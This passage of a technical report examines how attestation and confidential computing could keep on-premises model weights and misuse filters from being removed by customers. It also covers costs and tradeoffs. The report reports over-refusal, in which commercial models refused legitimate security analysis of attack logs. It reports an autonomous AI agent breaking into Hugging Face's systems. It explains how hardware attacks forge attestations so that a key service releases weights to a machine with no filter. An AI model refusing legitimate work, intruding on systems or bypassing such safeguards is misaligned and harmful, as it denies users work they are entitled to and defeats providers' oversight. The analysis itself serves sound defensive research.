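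In the published designs, authorization serves to prevent copying of the model, not to screen requests. TransLinkGuard's stated purpose is to protect intellectual property, and its TEE rearranges activations for any request. According to *MirageNet* (2026), the decryption routines usually stay in the TEE and are accessible only with the developer's authorization. This restricts who can run the model, but not what they can ask it.

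In *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025), the TEE checks for a hidden watermark in the model's activations. This can reveal that someone has replaced the approved model, which would help enforcement, but it doesn't test whether a request is harmful. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on attacks and defences for models on users' devices and found that half of the defences were meant to protect intellectual property. No one appears to have published a test of per-request authorization as a safeguard against misuse.

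TransLinkGuard could include a safeguard in the TEE, since activations pass through it between layers. A probe there could detect signs of a dangerous request, and the TEE could then stop rearranging activations. A simple probe for LLaMA2-7B needs one weight for each of 4,096 activations, or about 8 KB, which would fit easily in protected memory. The check could run offline and keep the prompt on the device. To ban a user, though, the provider would need the TEE to require regular renewal, which would limit offline use.

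The disguise would also have to prevent the user from recovering the weights, since anyone who recovers them can run the model without the TEE. Even a perfect disguise might not protect the model's refusals, because a user could alter the weights on the GPU or the results it returns. TEESLICE can check the GPU's arithmetic, but a design that only hides the weights cannot detect such changes. The 2026 tests cover only users who follow the procedure and observe, and they exclude attacks on the TEE hardware itself.

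## Releasing weights only to hardware that proves what it runs

Designers shield parts of a model, or disguise its weights, because the TEE in a phone or laptop is too small and slow to run the whole model. This limit has largely disappeared on servers. Recent Intel and AMD processors can protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. NVIDIA's data-center GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the GPU, where most of the model's computation happens. With this technology, which the industry calls confidential computing, a provider can put a complete model on a machine it doesn't own without exposing any of the weights.

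*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), sets out principles for such a system. It describes three parties that don't trust each other. The model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, the user wants to keep prompts and answers private, and the operator of the machines wants to assure both that it can't see either. A company that runs the model on its own premises is both user and operator. This is the hardest case for a safeguard, because anyone there who wants to misuse the model controls the machine it runs on. The paper is about protecting weights and prompts, but the same methods could enforce a filter.

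### From encrypted file to running model

NVIDIA has a reference design for running closed models on customers' premises. Its steps, as NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* and the Pattern Labs paper describe them, are broadly these:

1. The provider encrypts the weights and sends them to the customer with an image, a package that contains an operating system and the program that runs the model. The decryption key stays with a separate key service.
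2. The customer starts the image as a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the rest of the computer can't read it. The GPU starts in confidential mode, and the two chips set up an encrypted link.
3. The hardware measures the software as it loads.
4. The virtual machine creates a new public key and a matching private key. It asks the hardware for an attestation, a signed document that contains the measurements and the public key. The GPU adds a signed report about itself.
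5. The key service checks the signatures and compares the measurements with those the provider has approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
6. Only that virtual machine has the private key, so only it can recover the weights' key. It decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering requests.

The customer's administrators can switch the machine off or refuse to start it. If the hardware works as intended, they can't read the weights or attach debugging tools.

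The measurements are hashes, short codes that change unpredictably when any part of the data changes. Suppose the machine loads pieces of software c₁, c₂ and so on, and H is the function that computes a hash. The hardware starts from a fixed value m₀ and updates it with each piece:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ))

The symbol ‖ means the two codes are joined end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a change to any piece changes the final measurement. Nobody knows a practical way to find different software that gives the same measurement.

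### Tying a filter to the key

Suppose the approved image includes a filter that screens every prompt and answer. If a customer deletes or alters the filter, the final measurement changes. The computer still runs, but the key service does not release the key, so the model weights stay encrypted.

The provider can protect other safeguards in the same way. The measured software can limit the number of requests, hide the scores behind each answer and block fine-tuning. Refusals trained into the weights would then be much harder to remove than in SOLID, which lets customers retrain almost every layer.

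This arrangement also eases the conflict between privacy and screening in split models. The filter reads the whole conversation as ordinary text inside protected memory, and the provider doesn't have to see any of it.

But the measurement has to cover everything that affects the filter. If an unmeasured file contains a setting that turns the filter off, a customer can change that setting without changing the measurement. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) calls gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely failure, and the security company Trail of Bits also emphasized them in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

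A program can also be present at launch but never run, or someone may alter it later through a flaw in the operating system. Tinfoil, a company that hosts private AI services, reduces these risks with a small measured program that runs first. This program enforces a configuration file that the measurement also covers, and collects attestations from attached devices such as GPUs.

### Who controls the key and the code

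The key service decides which software may run the model, so whoever controls it can bypass every safeguard in the image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it:

- **A cloud company's standard key service.** This is the most convenient choice. But an intruder who takes over the provider's cloud account could edit the rules and decrypt the weights.
- **A server that the provider owns.** This removes the risk from the cloud account. The provider then has to secure the server and its connection to customers, and write software that checks attestations correctly.
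- **The TEE itself.** The key never leaves protected memory, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, which makes this hard to build.

Their paper warns that if only software rules protect the key, letting anyone but the model's owner control it breaks the guarantee. A provider that wants to enforce a filter against the customer therefore can't let the customer run an ordinary key service. The paper also recommends logging every key release and, for particularly risky models, keeping the service offline except when a machine needs the key.

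The provider also wants to know that the software in the image won't leak the weights, and the customer wants to know that it won't leak prompts. One solution is to publish the source code with a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the code and get the same file. Each side can then inspect the code and confirm that its measurement matches the one the hardware reports.

Publishing the filter would help a hostile customer study its weaknesses. The provider could instead encrypt the filter along with the model, but the customer would then be less sure what the filter does with prompts. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* suggests that the parties can agree on signed files, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code. A secret filter threatens privacy less if it has no network connection to send data over. For the most sensitive deployments,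 NVIDIA says source review or an outside audit may still be necessary.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

The closest published experiment protects users from a dishonest developer, the reverse of protecting a provider's safeguard from users. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) consider people who use an agent (an AI system that can take actions with software tools) on someone else's server. The developer says a guardrail checks the agent's behavior, but users can't see whether it does.

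In their design, a TEE loads and measures a public program that contains the guardrail. The developer then adds the agent, which stays secret and unmeasured. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the public program. For a request x and a response r, the program obtains an attestation that includes its own measurement and the code

d = H(x, r)

The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the published program, and recomputes d from the conversation. If everything matches, the response came from the program with the guardrail.

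Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100 and the response in another 100. The check detected every change. The cryptography should detect such changes every time, so these tests mainly confirm that the researchers built the system correctly.

| Task | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
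|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 checks for unsafe content | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent responds, same test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki checks facts | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Agent responds, same test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Creating the attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of about one cent, an 18.5-fold increase, because the protected software needed much more memory.

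These figures don't include running a language model inside the TEE, because the program sent text to GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 over the internet. The attestation could show that the program sent text to a guardrail service, but users still had to trust the service itself. A safeguard on a customer's premises would need both the main model and the guardrail's model to run inside protected hardware.

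Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove that the agent is safe. In their test, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A malicious developer can study the public guardrail and find ways around it. The agent, which the developer keeps secret, might also exploit a flaw in the measured program, especially if it can run commands inside the TEE. The researchers suggest limiting the secret part to text instructions that can't run as code.

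### Linking a model to its test results

A provider can also attest to how a particular model performed in a safety test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a company that won't share its weights and an auditor who won't share the test questions. Both encrypt their secrets and send them to a TEE. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that links the score to hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions. It then publishes the statement in a public log.

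When someone later uses the model, another TEE checks the weights' hash against the log and stops if they differ. If they match, it signs each answer to show which audited model produced it. A key service could require a similar record before releasing a model. That record would add evidence about how the approved model and its filter perform, which measuring the software alone can't provide.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on an ordinary CPU, with each weight rounded to four bits to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the full-precision model on an unprotected GPU. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on a similar CPU without one and $0.12 on the GPU. The TEE was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for the CPU without a TEE. Most of the difference comes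 from using a CPU, so these results are a poor guide to what the same system would cost on a confidential GPU.

Rounding also lowered accuracy. The model in the TEE answered 51.4% of MMLU questions correctly, against 58.9% for the full-precision version on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues' scheme lets a provider audit a rounded version and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the first came from the second. The attestation doesn't show that the two are equally safe.

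### What a correct attestation leaves open

Even a perfect attestation answers only some of the questions that matter for a safeguard.

| Question | What attestation contributes |
|---|---|
| Did genuine hardware load the approved software? | Proves it, if the hardware and its signing keys are secure |
| Does that software send every request through the filter? | Identifies the code, which someone then has to review |
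| Does the filter recognize dangerous requests? | Nothing; this requires testing |
| Could a flaw in the software expose the weights? | Identifies the version, but doesn't find flaws |
| Is a harmless request part of a harmful project? | Nothing; this requires information from other requests |

Software flaws are particularly serious when the weights are on a customer's premises. A hosted provider can repair a flaw on its own server, but someone could use the same flaw at a customer's site to copy the weights, and no later repair would get them back. NVIDIA lists vulnerable code inside the virtual machine among the threats its design doesn't address, along with a compromised key-service administrator, side channels and physical attack.

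A private system also makes it harder to detect when a user splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. Schnabl and colleagues start every session in a fresh virtual machine with empty memory, so no trace of earlier prompts remains. This protects privacy, but it means a filter can judge only one session at a time.

A provider could save an encrypted history for the filter to use, but the customer controls the disk and might delete the history or restore an older copy. A restart could also reset a count of failed attempts to get around the filter. Even a complete history wouldn't include what the customer asked another model.

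### Monitoring without reading conversations

Gloria Z argues in a post that people too readily assume they have to give up privacy to prevent misuse. The post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, and doesn't necessarily represent its views. A government or company could require every conversation to pass through measured software with filters, access controls and logging, instead of collecting everyone's chats. If a filter flagged something, a second private system would decide what to do. An outside auditor could check the code and attestations without reading the conversations.

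This is a good reason not to treat encrypted AI services as incompatible with safeguards. But this approach replaces trust in the company that runs the service with trust in the software and the chip. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is hard to audit. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA create or certify the keys that sign attestations, so anyone who gained that power could forge an attestation without owning a genuine chip. Open chip designs would make some parts easier to inspect, but not the factories or the handling of the keys.

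Attestation can also be incomplete, because it describes one virtual machine and the same computer could run another with no safeguards. In Gloria Z's example, a data center has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. An owner who secretly used 1% of that capacity could perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

A company protecting its own encrypted model has much less reason to worry about a second virtual machine, because that machine wouldn't get the key. A government trying to restrict all dangerous models does have to worry, because the second machine could run an open-weight model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI systems in use and found that the technical building blocks for 15 of them are already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

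### Making the GPU refuse unapproved models

The LessWrong post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes extending control to open-weight models by having GPUs load only models that have a certificate of compliance with a safety standard. The post compares these certificates to the ones that allow browsers to make encrypted connections to websites. It suggests building the check into CUDA, the software that programs use to run calculations on NVIDIA's chips.

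The post acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably certify that a model is safe, so it proposes a simpler check of whether the model is an unmodified original from its developer. This could block versions with their refusals removed, but it would also block harmless fine-tuned versions, so the post considers limiting the rule to especially powerful models. An unmodified model can also be dangerous if its developer did little to make it safe.

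NVIDIA would also have little commercial reason to restrict what its customers can run. A commenter suggests putting the check in the chip itself, as Apple does to stop iPhones from running unapproved software. The commenter also cites an expert who thinks NVIDIA's attestation hardware has probably had little testing and may contain flaws. The post's writer has built a demonstration with AMD's protected virtual machines, but thinks incentives and industry agreement are harder problems than the engineering.

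A GPU would also need a way to recognize which calculations belong to a powerful language model, because it multiplies matrices for scientific simulations and many other purposes. Confidential computing avoids this problem because the provider controls the key to a particular model, but the key no longer restricts access once the weights are public.

### The cost of confidential mode

Running a whole model in protected hardware is now far faster than using designs that split or disguise it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama2-7B on Intel CPUs and on the H100, the first NVIDIA GPU with a confidential mode. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré) tested models of several sizes on the H100.

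*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) cover NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. The table shows how much less text or how many fewer requests the hardware handled per second in confidential mode.

| Study | Hardware and model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Intel CPU, 7 billion weights | 5–11% |
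| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, 7 billion weights | 4–8% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, 3 billion weights | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100, 32 billion weights | 0.3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, tuned software, 229 billion weights | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, same model and software | about 3% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, various models before tuning | 13–27% |

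Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. On a B300, multiplying large matrices ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The delays come from communication between the CPU and the GPU, which the hardware encrypts. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction to start a calculation took about 12 microseconds longer on a B200. A test program that sent 181 such instructions for each step of text generation took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the program bundled the instructions, it took only 1.04 times as long.

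Faster GPUs can make the problem look worse because they speed up everything except communication. The same software lost about 10% of its speed on a cheaper Blackwell chip and 26% on the B300. Yin and Wang closed 57% of the gap in one test by changing a single setting. They ran most of their measurements once, and both Blackwell papers come from companies that work on confidential computing. In both papers, software choices mattered far more than encryption alone.

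The effect of serving many users at once is less clear. Chrapek and colleagues found that the loss on the H100 shrank as they processed more requests together, but Biderman and colleagues found that it grew sharply at 32 or more requests. The two groups used different software and settings.

Starting up also adds some delay. Biderman and colleagues found that attestation took two to six seconds at the start of each chat. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion weights using standard software, but 8.4 seconds using a loader designed for confidential mode.

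Large models pose another difficulty because they need several GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 doesn't protect its direct links to other GPUs, so confidential data has to take a slower route through the CPU. Blackwell can encrypt these links, but Yin and Wang found that the attestation on a B300 system doesn't cover the software that manages the connections between GPUs, or that software's routing settings.

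### What companies offer

Confidential AI is already a commercial product. Fortanix (2025) announced a system with NVIDIA that runs on a customer's premises and releases keys only after attestation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists an on-premises service from Dell and SpaceXAI that protects the model's weights and the customer's data. It also mentions a voice service from Deepgram and Fortanix, as well as plans to use NVIDIA chips in Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

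Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted protects prompts and answers on machines that Cohere manages. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that the customer's software checks the attestation before it sends anything, then encrypts each request so that only the TEE can read it. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, the company can't read the prompts or answers. It can still see measures such as speed, usage and the timing and volume of traffic, which would help it enforce a limit on requests.

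NVIDIA's reference design also favors privacy over monitoring. NVIDIA's *Introduction* says that the model provider doesn't see inputs or outputs, and NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* recommends not logging their contents by default. The provider decides what goes into the image, so it could include a misuse filter. But these products are advertised as keeping weights secret, data private or both. No company appears to sell attestation as a way to stop its own customers from removing a misuse safeguard.

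OpenAI is exploring the idea. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk about the company's work, Tetali argues that confidential computing can support strong guardrails without making routine human access to conversations the default. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. For example, if a filter wrongly blocks a doctor, someone has to review the decision, but the hospital may not want outsiders to see the conversation.

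### Updates, bans and working offline

Attestation makes software updates more work because every change to the software changes its measurement. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for new reference measurements and fresh approval before the key service accepts an updated image. A provider that improves its filter every week would have to repeat this process each time, and customers would have to install each version.

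The provider also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise, a customer could deliberately run an old image with a known flaw and use the flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". An attacker may also save an encrypted model now in the hope of decrypting it years later, perhaps with a quantum computer.

The provider can ban a customer by setting the key service to refuse that customer's requests. A machine that already has the key in memory can keep running until it restarts. For the ban to take effect sooner, the approved software would have to request permission again at regular intervals and stop unless permission is granted.

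That requirement limits offline use. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says that an offline site can store in advance the data needed to check the GPU's attestation. The site would also need a way to get the key, and the provider couldn't update the filter or revoke permission while the machine was offline.

A temporary license is a possible compromise. With a 30-day license, a ship or remote clinic could use the model for a month without a connection, but a customer banned on the first day could also keep using it for a month. With a one-hour license, a ban would take effect within an hour, but honest customers would lose the model whenever their connection failed for longer than that. Either license would require the protected software to have a clock that the customer couldn't turn back.

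## Physical attacks on protected hardware

Every rule in the measured software, including the clock for a temporary license, depends on the chip's owner being unable to extract its secrets. Chipmakers designed confidential computing for a different situation, typically one in which a customer rents a machine in a cloud company's data center and wants protection from that company's administrators and software. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes this as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data.

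Protected hardware is supposed to stay secure even if an attacker controls all the software on the machine, but this assumes that someone trustworthy controls physical access to it. When a provider sends its model to a customer's premises, the hardware has to protect against the customer, who can open the case.

### Encryption that repeats itself

Most protected data sits in memory chips outside the processor, so the processor encrypts the data on its way out and decrypts it on its way back. Someone who attaches equipment to the connection sees only the encrypted version.

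On current server chips, writing the same data to the same memory address under the same key produces the same encrypted result each time. If a filter always stored its verdict, "allow" or "refuse", at one address, an observer without the key would see two encrypted values there. After learning what one of them meant, the observer would know every later verdict.

Intel (2026) acknowledges in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* that this encryption keeps data secret only from someone who sees the encrypted memory once. The table gives Intel's ratings of its memory protection. The stronger mode stores a short code with each piece of data to detect changes.

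| What the attacker tries to do | Protection from software | Protection from physical attack, basic mode | Protection from physical attack, stronger mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | yes | partial | partial |
| Alter data | yes | no | partial |
| Put back an older copy of the data | yes | no | no |

Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had better memory encryption than its later ones for servers. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel gave up some of its guarantees to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. This made room for large programs on servers, but it also made physical attacks easier.

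### What the researchers broke

Chuang, Seto and their colleagues announced the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. They built a device for less than $1,000 that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Both would be hard for an outsider to get in a cloud data center, but a customer with a server on its own premises already has them.

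On fully updated Intel servers, which Intel's system rated as fully trusted, the team extracted a key that certifies the machine's attestations. They could then sign false attestations for any computer. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they extracted a signing key from a program running in a confidential virtual machine. This shows that secrets can leak from AMD's protected memory, but it is a weaker result than forging AMD's own attestations.

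The team defeated NVIDIA's checks without breaking its chips. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a GPU's confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor with its own protection. Once the team could forge the processor's attestation, they could present a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as if that GPU were in their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's check while running without any protection.

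Guarding the attestation keys better would not be enough, because other secrets in protected memory can be stolen directly. Secret Network, a blockchain project that keeps its transactions private, shares one master key among all the machines that validate them. Researchers extracted a single machine's private key from protected memory and used it to get the master key, without forging an attestation. The key to a model's weights would be in the same kind of memory.

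Two attacks on an older generation of memory came out shortly before. WireTap, from the same group, extracted an attestation key from Intel's SGX with equipment that cost about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module costing less than €50 to reach protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, and KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace.

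All this work concerns whether keys stay secret and whether attestations can be trusted. None of the demonstrations involved a commercial model's encrypted weights or a misuse filter, but how a key service works implies consequences for both.

### One key, one copy

The key service's only evidence about the customer's machine is its attestation. A customer with an extracted signing key can forge an attestation for an ordinary computer, including the measurements of the approved software and its filter. The service then sends the key it holds to a machine that runs no filter and lets the customer read everything in memory.

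The customer now has the equivalent of an open-weight model and can share it with everyone else. Unlike the attacks on disguised weights, this attack works even if the model has no public ancestor, so a frontier model trained from scratch is equally exposed.

The risk also grows with the number of customers, because one leak is enough. If each of 1,000 customers independently had a one in 1,000 chance of extracting the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

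1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 10,000 customers, a leak would be almost certain. These probabilities are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. But a leading model's weights are so valuable that having to buy $1,000 of equipment would not deter a serious thief.

A single failure usually harms the provider less when its server holds part of the model. A customer who gets past the server's filter receives forbidden answers until someone notices. The provider can then close the account, repair the filter or change the withheld layers for all users at once. A substitute the customer has already trained would keep working, but it may be worse than the original and won't include later improvements.

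Theft of the withheld layers from the provider's server would be as permanent as theft from a TEE, but the thief would have to break into a machine that the provider guards and can repair. The owner of an on-premises server can attack its TEE in private for as long as necessary, and can buy another server if the first one breaks.

### The chipmakers' replies

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm, whose designs are also used in servers, said after Battering RAM that its guarantees don't cover physical access.

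Schneier objects that physical access is what this hardware is supposed to protect against. The companies' technical documents don't support him, but some of their other statements do. Kodalapura, in an article on Intel's website, lists protection from simple physical attacks, such as probing memory, among the goals of Intel's confidential virtual machines. In its *2026 Intel Platform Security Report*, Intel (2026) says its technology shields proprietary models from reverse engineering and lists customers' premises among the places it can run. A provider deciding whether to send out its weights should rely on the ratings in the table above, which cover much less.

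Intel has told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Its technical paper suggests that programs mix random values into sensitive data, using new values for each write. Adding random values only once makes the set of encrypted values larger, but they still repeat. Varying the data takes extra memory. One proposal, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, fills half of each encrypted block with a counter, which doubles the space the data needs. That would be practical for a few keys but expensive for hundreds of gigabytes of weights, and it wouldn't stop someone from restoring an older copy of the data.

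The companies do fix some flaws that allow physical attacks. In August 2026, AMD disclosed one that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor inside its server chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) places the attack outside the company's threat model but lists fixes for it, which AMD had begun releasing the previous November. The fixes are to firmware, which is much easier to replace than an encryption circuit.

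A customer who runs the machine can also attack it through software. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that needs no physical access, succeeds 100% of the time, and lets a malicious host fully access AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestations. AMD designed its protection to stop malicious hosts, so this attack is within its scope.

### New hardware in 2026

AMD's next server processors, code-named Venice, may resist physical attacks better. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among their new features but doesn't specify which attacks these cover. The largest model was due in the last quarter of 2026, and TechRadar expects the full range in 2027 (*AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*). Until AMD publishes details and outsiders test the chips, a provider has little reason to assume they would stop TEE.fail.

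NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 system encrypts all the connections among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. This protects links between chips that the H100 left exposed. NVIDIA also offers "Confidential Bare Metal", which it says will let developers of frontier models run them on other companies' infrastructure. But encryption alone doesn't guarantee protection from a physical attacker, since TEE.fail succeeded against encrypted memory traffic. Resistance depends on whether the same data always produces the same ciphertext, and whether the hardware detects when someone alters data or restores an old copy.

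### Keeping the user away from the machine

Existing chips can't withstand physical attacks by their owners, so most published remedies try to control who can touch the chips. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as ways to secure a data center. These measures would suit a small company with a good connection, or a hospital that is allowed to send encrypted records to an outside facility. The result resembles ordinary hosting, except that neither the provider nor the data center is supposed to be able to read the prompts.

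Requiring the hardware to be kept in a data center independent of the customer would exclude offline users and anyone who has to keep data on their own premises. A bank's private data center wouldn't qualify, however secure, because its guards work for the customer. An independent data center would still have insiders who might attack the hardware. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes to a server's motherboard.

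An attestation doesn't normally reveal where a machine is, so the provider needs separate evidence that the machine is in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues report that blockchain projects are introducing two kinds of check. One verifies that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility. The other accepts only listed processors, which are known to be in safe places. With such a list, a signing key from a processor on somebody's desk would be useless because that processor wouldn't be listed.

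Secret Network belongs to Proof of Cloud, an initiative in which operators verify one another's hardware. Secret Network says a physical attack on its own cloud machines is essentially impossible, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. Operators would have to keep checking a machine after it joined the list of verified machines, in case someone moved it. According to StorageReview, Venice's processors will also carry an attestable manufacturing history, which could help show where a chip came from but not where it is now.

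Proof of location serves the same users as a guarded data center. It might also serve a hospital that let an independent firm lock up and watch a server in the hospital's building. The hospital's records would stay on site, but its technicians couldn't open the server.

A sealed enclosure is the only one of these measures that could serve a ship or a remote clinic without a connection. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that protecting a whole system from physical threats would require the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules, small devices that banks and others use to store keys. The enclosure would have to detect an intrusion and erase the keys before an attacker could take the weights. A seal that only shows signs of tampering is of little use, because the weights may be gone by the time an inspector sees it.

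An enclosure that erases its keys when it detects tampering is harder to build around an AI server than around a small module, because the server produces far more heat and technicians need to replace parts that fail. An accidental erasure would also leave an offline clinic without its model until the provider could send new keys. There appears to be no published test of such an enclosure around a server running a large model.

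The provider can also stop trusting a processor whose key has leaked. Intel already has a way to renew trust after a flaw, and its *Platform Security Guidance* tracks the necessary updates for each processor. But somebody has to discover the leak first, and the machines in the TEE.fail experiments still had fully trusted status when the team extracted their keys. Revoking a key prevents its holder from obtaining the next version of a model but doesn't protect a version already decrypted.

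Revocation suits users who connect regularly, wherever their machines are, but it affects an offline machine only when its license expires.

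## How far a partly withheld model can reduce misuse

A customer with the right equipment can defeat current protected hardware, but most people who might misuse a model have neither the equipment nor the skill. A safeguard can therefore prevent a good deal of harm even if experts can get past it. The amount of harm it prevents also depends on which other models people can get and how often the safeguard interferes with legitimate work.

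### When a removable safeguard is worth having

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the choice between releasing and withholding an AI model that is both useful and dangerous. The paper divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can remove safeguards or find a substitute. Opportunistic adversaries use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organizations and volunteers who protect computer systems.

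Part of the analysis compares two open-weight releases of the same model, one with ordinary safeguards and one with almost none. Suppose opportunistic misuse does harm m each year, and the safeguards deter a share δ of it. Defenders using the model could prevent harm βd, where d is their ability and β the harm that each unit of ability prevents, but the safeguards cost them a share f of this. The safeguards do more good than harm when

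δm > βfd

The full condition has two more terms, one for other benefits to users and one for the lasting harm from copies that nobody can recall. With Commey's illustrative numbers (δ = 0.62, m = 0.62, f = 0.13 and d = 1.5), these two terms nearly cancel. If β is 1, the safeguards prevent 0.38 units of harm a year and cause 0.20, so they are worth having even though every sophisticated adversary can remove them.

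Withholding part of the model would probably raise δ. Once someone uploads an open-weight model with its refusals removed, unskilled users can download that version. If part of the model is missing, nobody can share a working copy until someone has extracted or replaced that part.

But f would probably rise too, because honest users couldn't remove a safeguard that refused them by mistake. If δ rose to 0.9 and f to 0.3, the safeguards would prevent 0.56 units of harm and cause 0.45, so their net benefit would fall by about 40%. These two values are invented, and the calculation leaves out any sophisticated adversaries that enforcement might stop, but a filter still needs to be more accurate if nobody can turn it off.

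Mistaken refusals can hinder legitimate security work, as happened at Hugging Face, the model download site. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into some of its systems, and staff wanted AI help to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands. Staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

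A commercial model in protected hardware on the same premises would have kept the records private, but it would also have refused if it used the same filter. The provider could prepare a second approved image with a looser filter and release its key only to identified emergency teams. Commey suggests a similar emergency mode for hosted models, with isolated workspaces and logs that reveal tampering.

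### What customers and defenders could gain

The strongest argument for partial withholding is that it could give people local use of models that developers would otherwise keep on their own servers. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people toward services and machines that nobody monitors. Gomes cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is evidence that people get around bans, but many of those employees may have wanted convenience rather than local computing.

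Partial withholding also lets a provider act on what it learns after release. If testers discover six months later that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon, the provider could change the layers on its server or stop renewing keys for the old software. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues say the response would have to shift to the wider ecosystem, such as download sites and hosting companies.

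A third use is to give defenders a head start. Selected organizations would receive the model early and use it to find and fix weaknesses before everyone else got it. If defenders put protection in place at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and the public release comes after τ years, Commey gives the chance that a defender finishes first as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

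At the paper's illustrative rates, defenders take about five months on average and adversaries about a year. A six-month head start succeeds 60% of the time, and even an unlimited one only 72%. The formula assumes that none of the selected defenders leaks the model. Sending the model only to attested machines would make that assumption more plausible, especially if the recipients were organizations with little reason to attack their own hardware.

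### Competing with free models

All these benefits shrink if people can download a model that is just as good. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are inexpensive, easy to customize and competitive with leading American ones.

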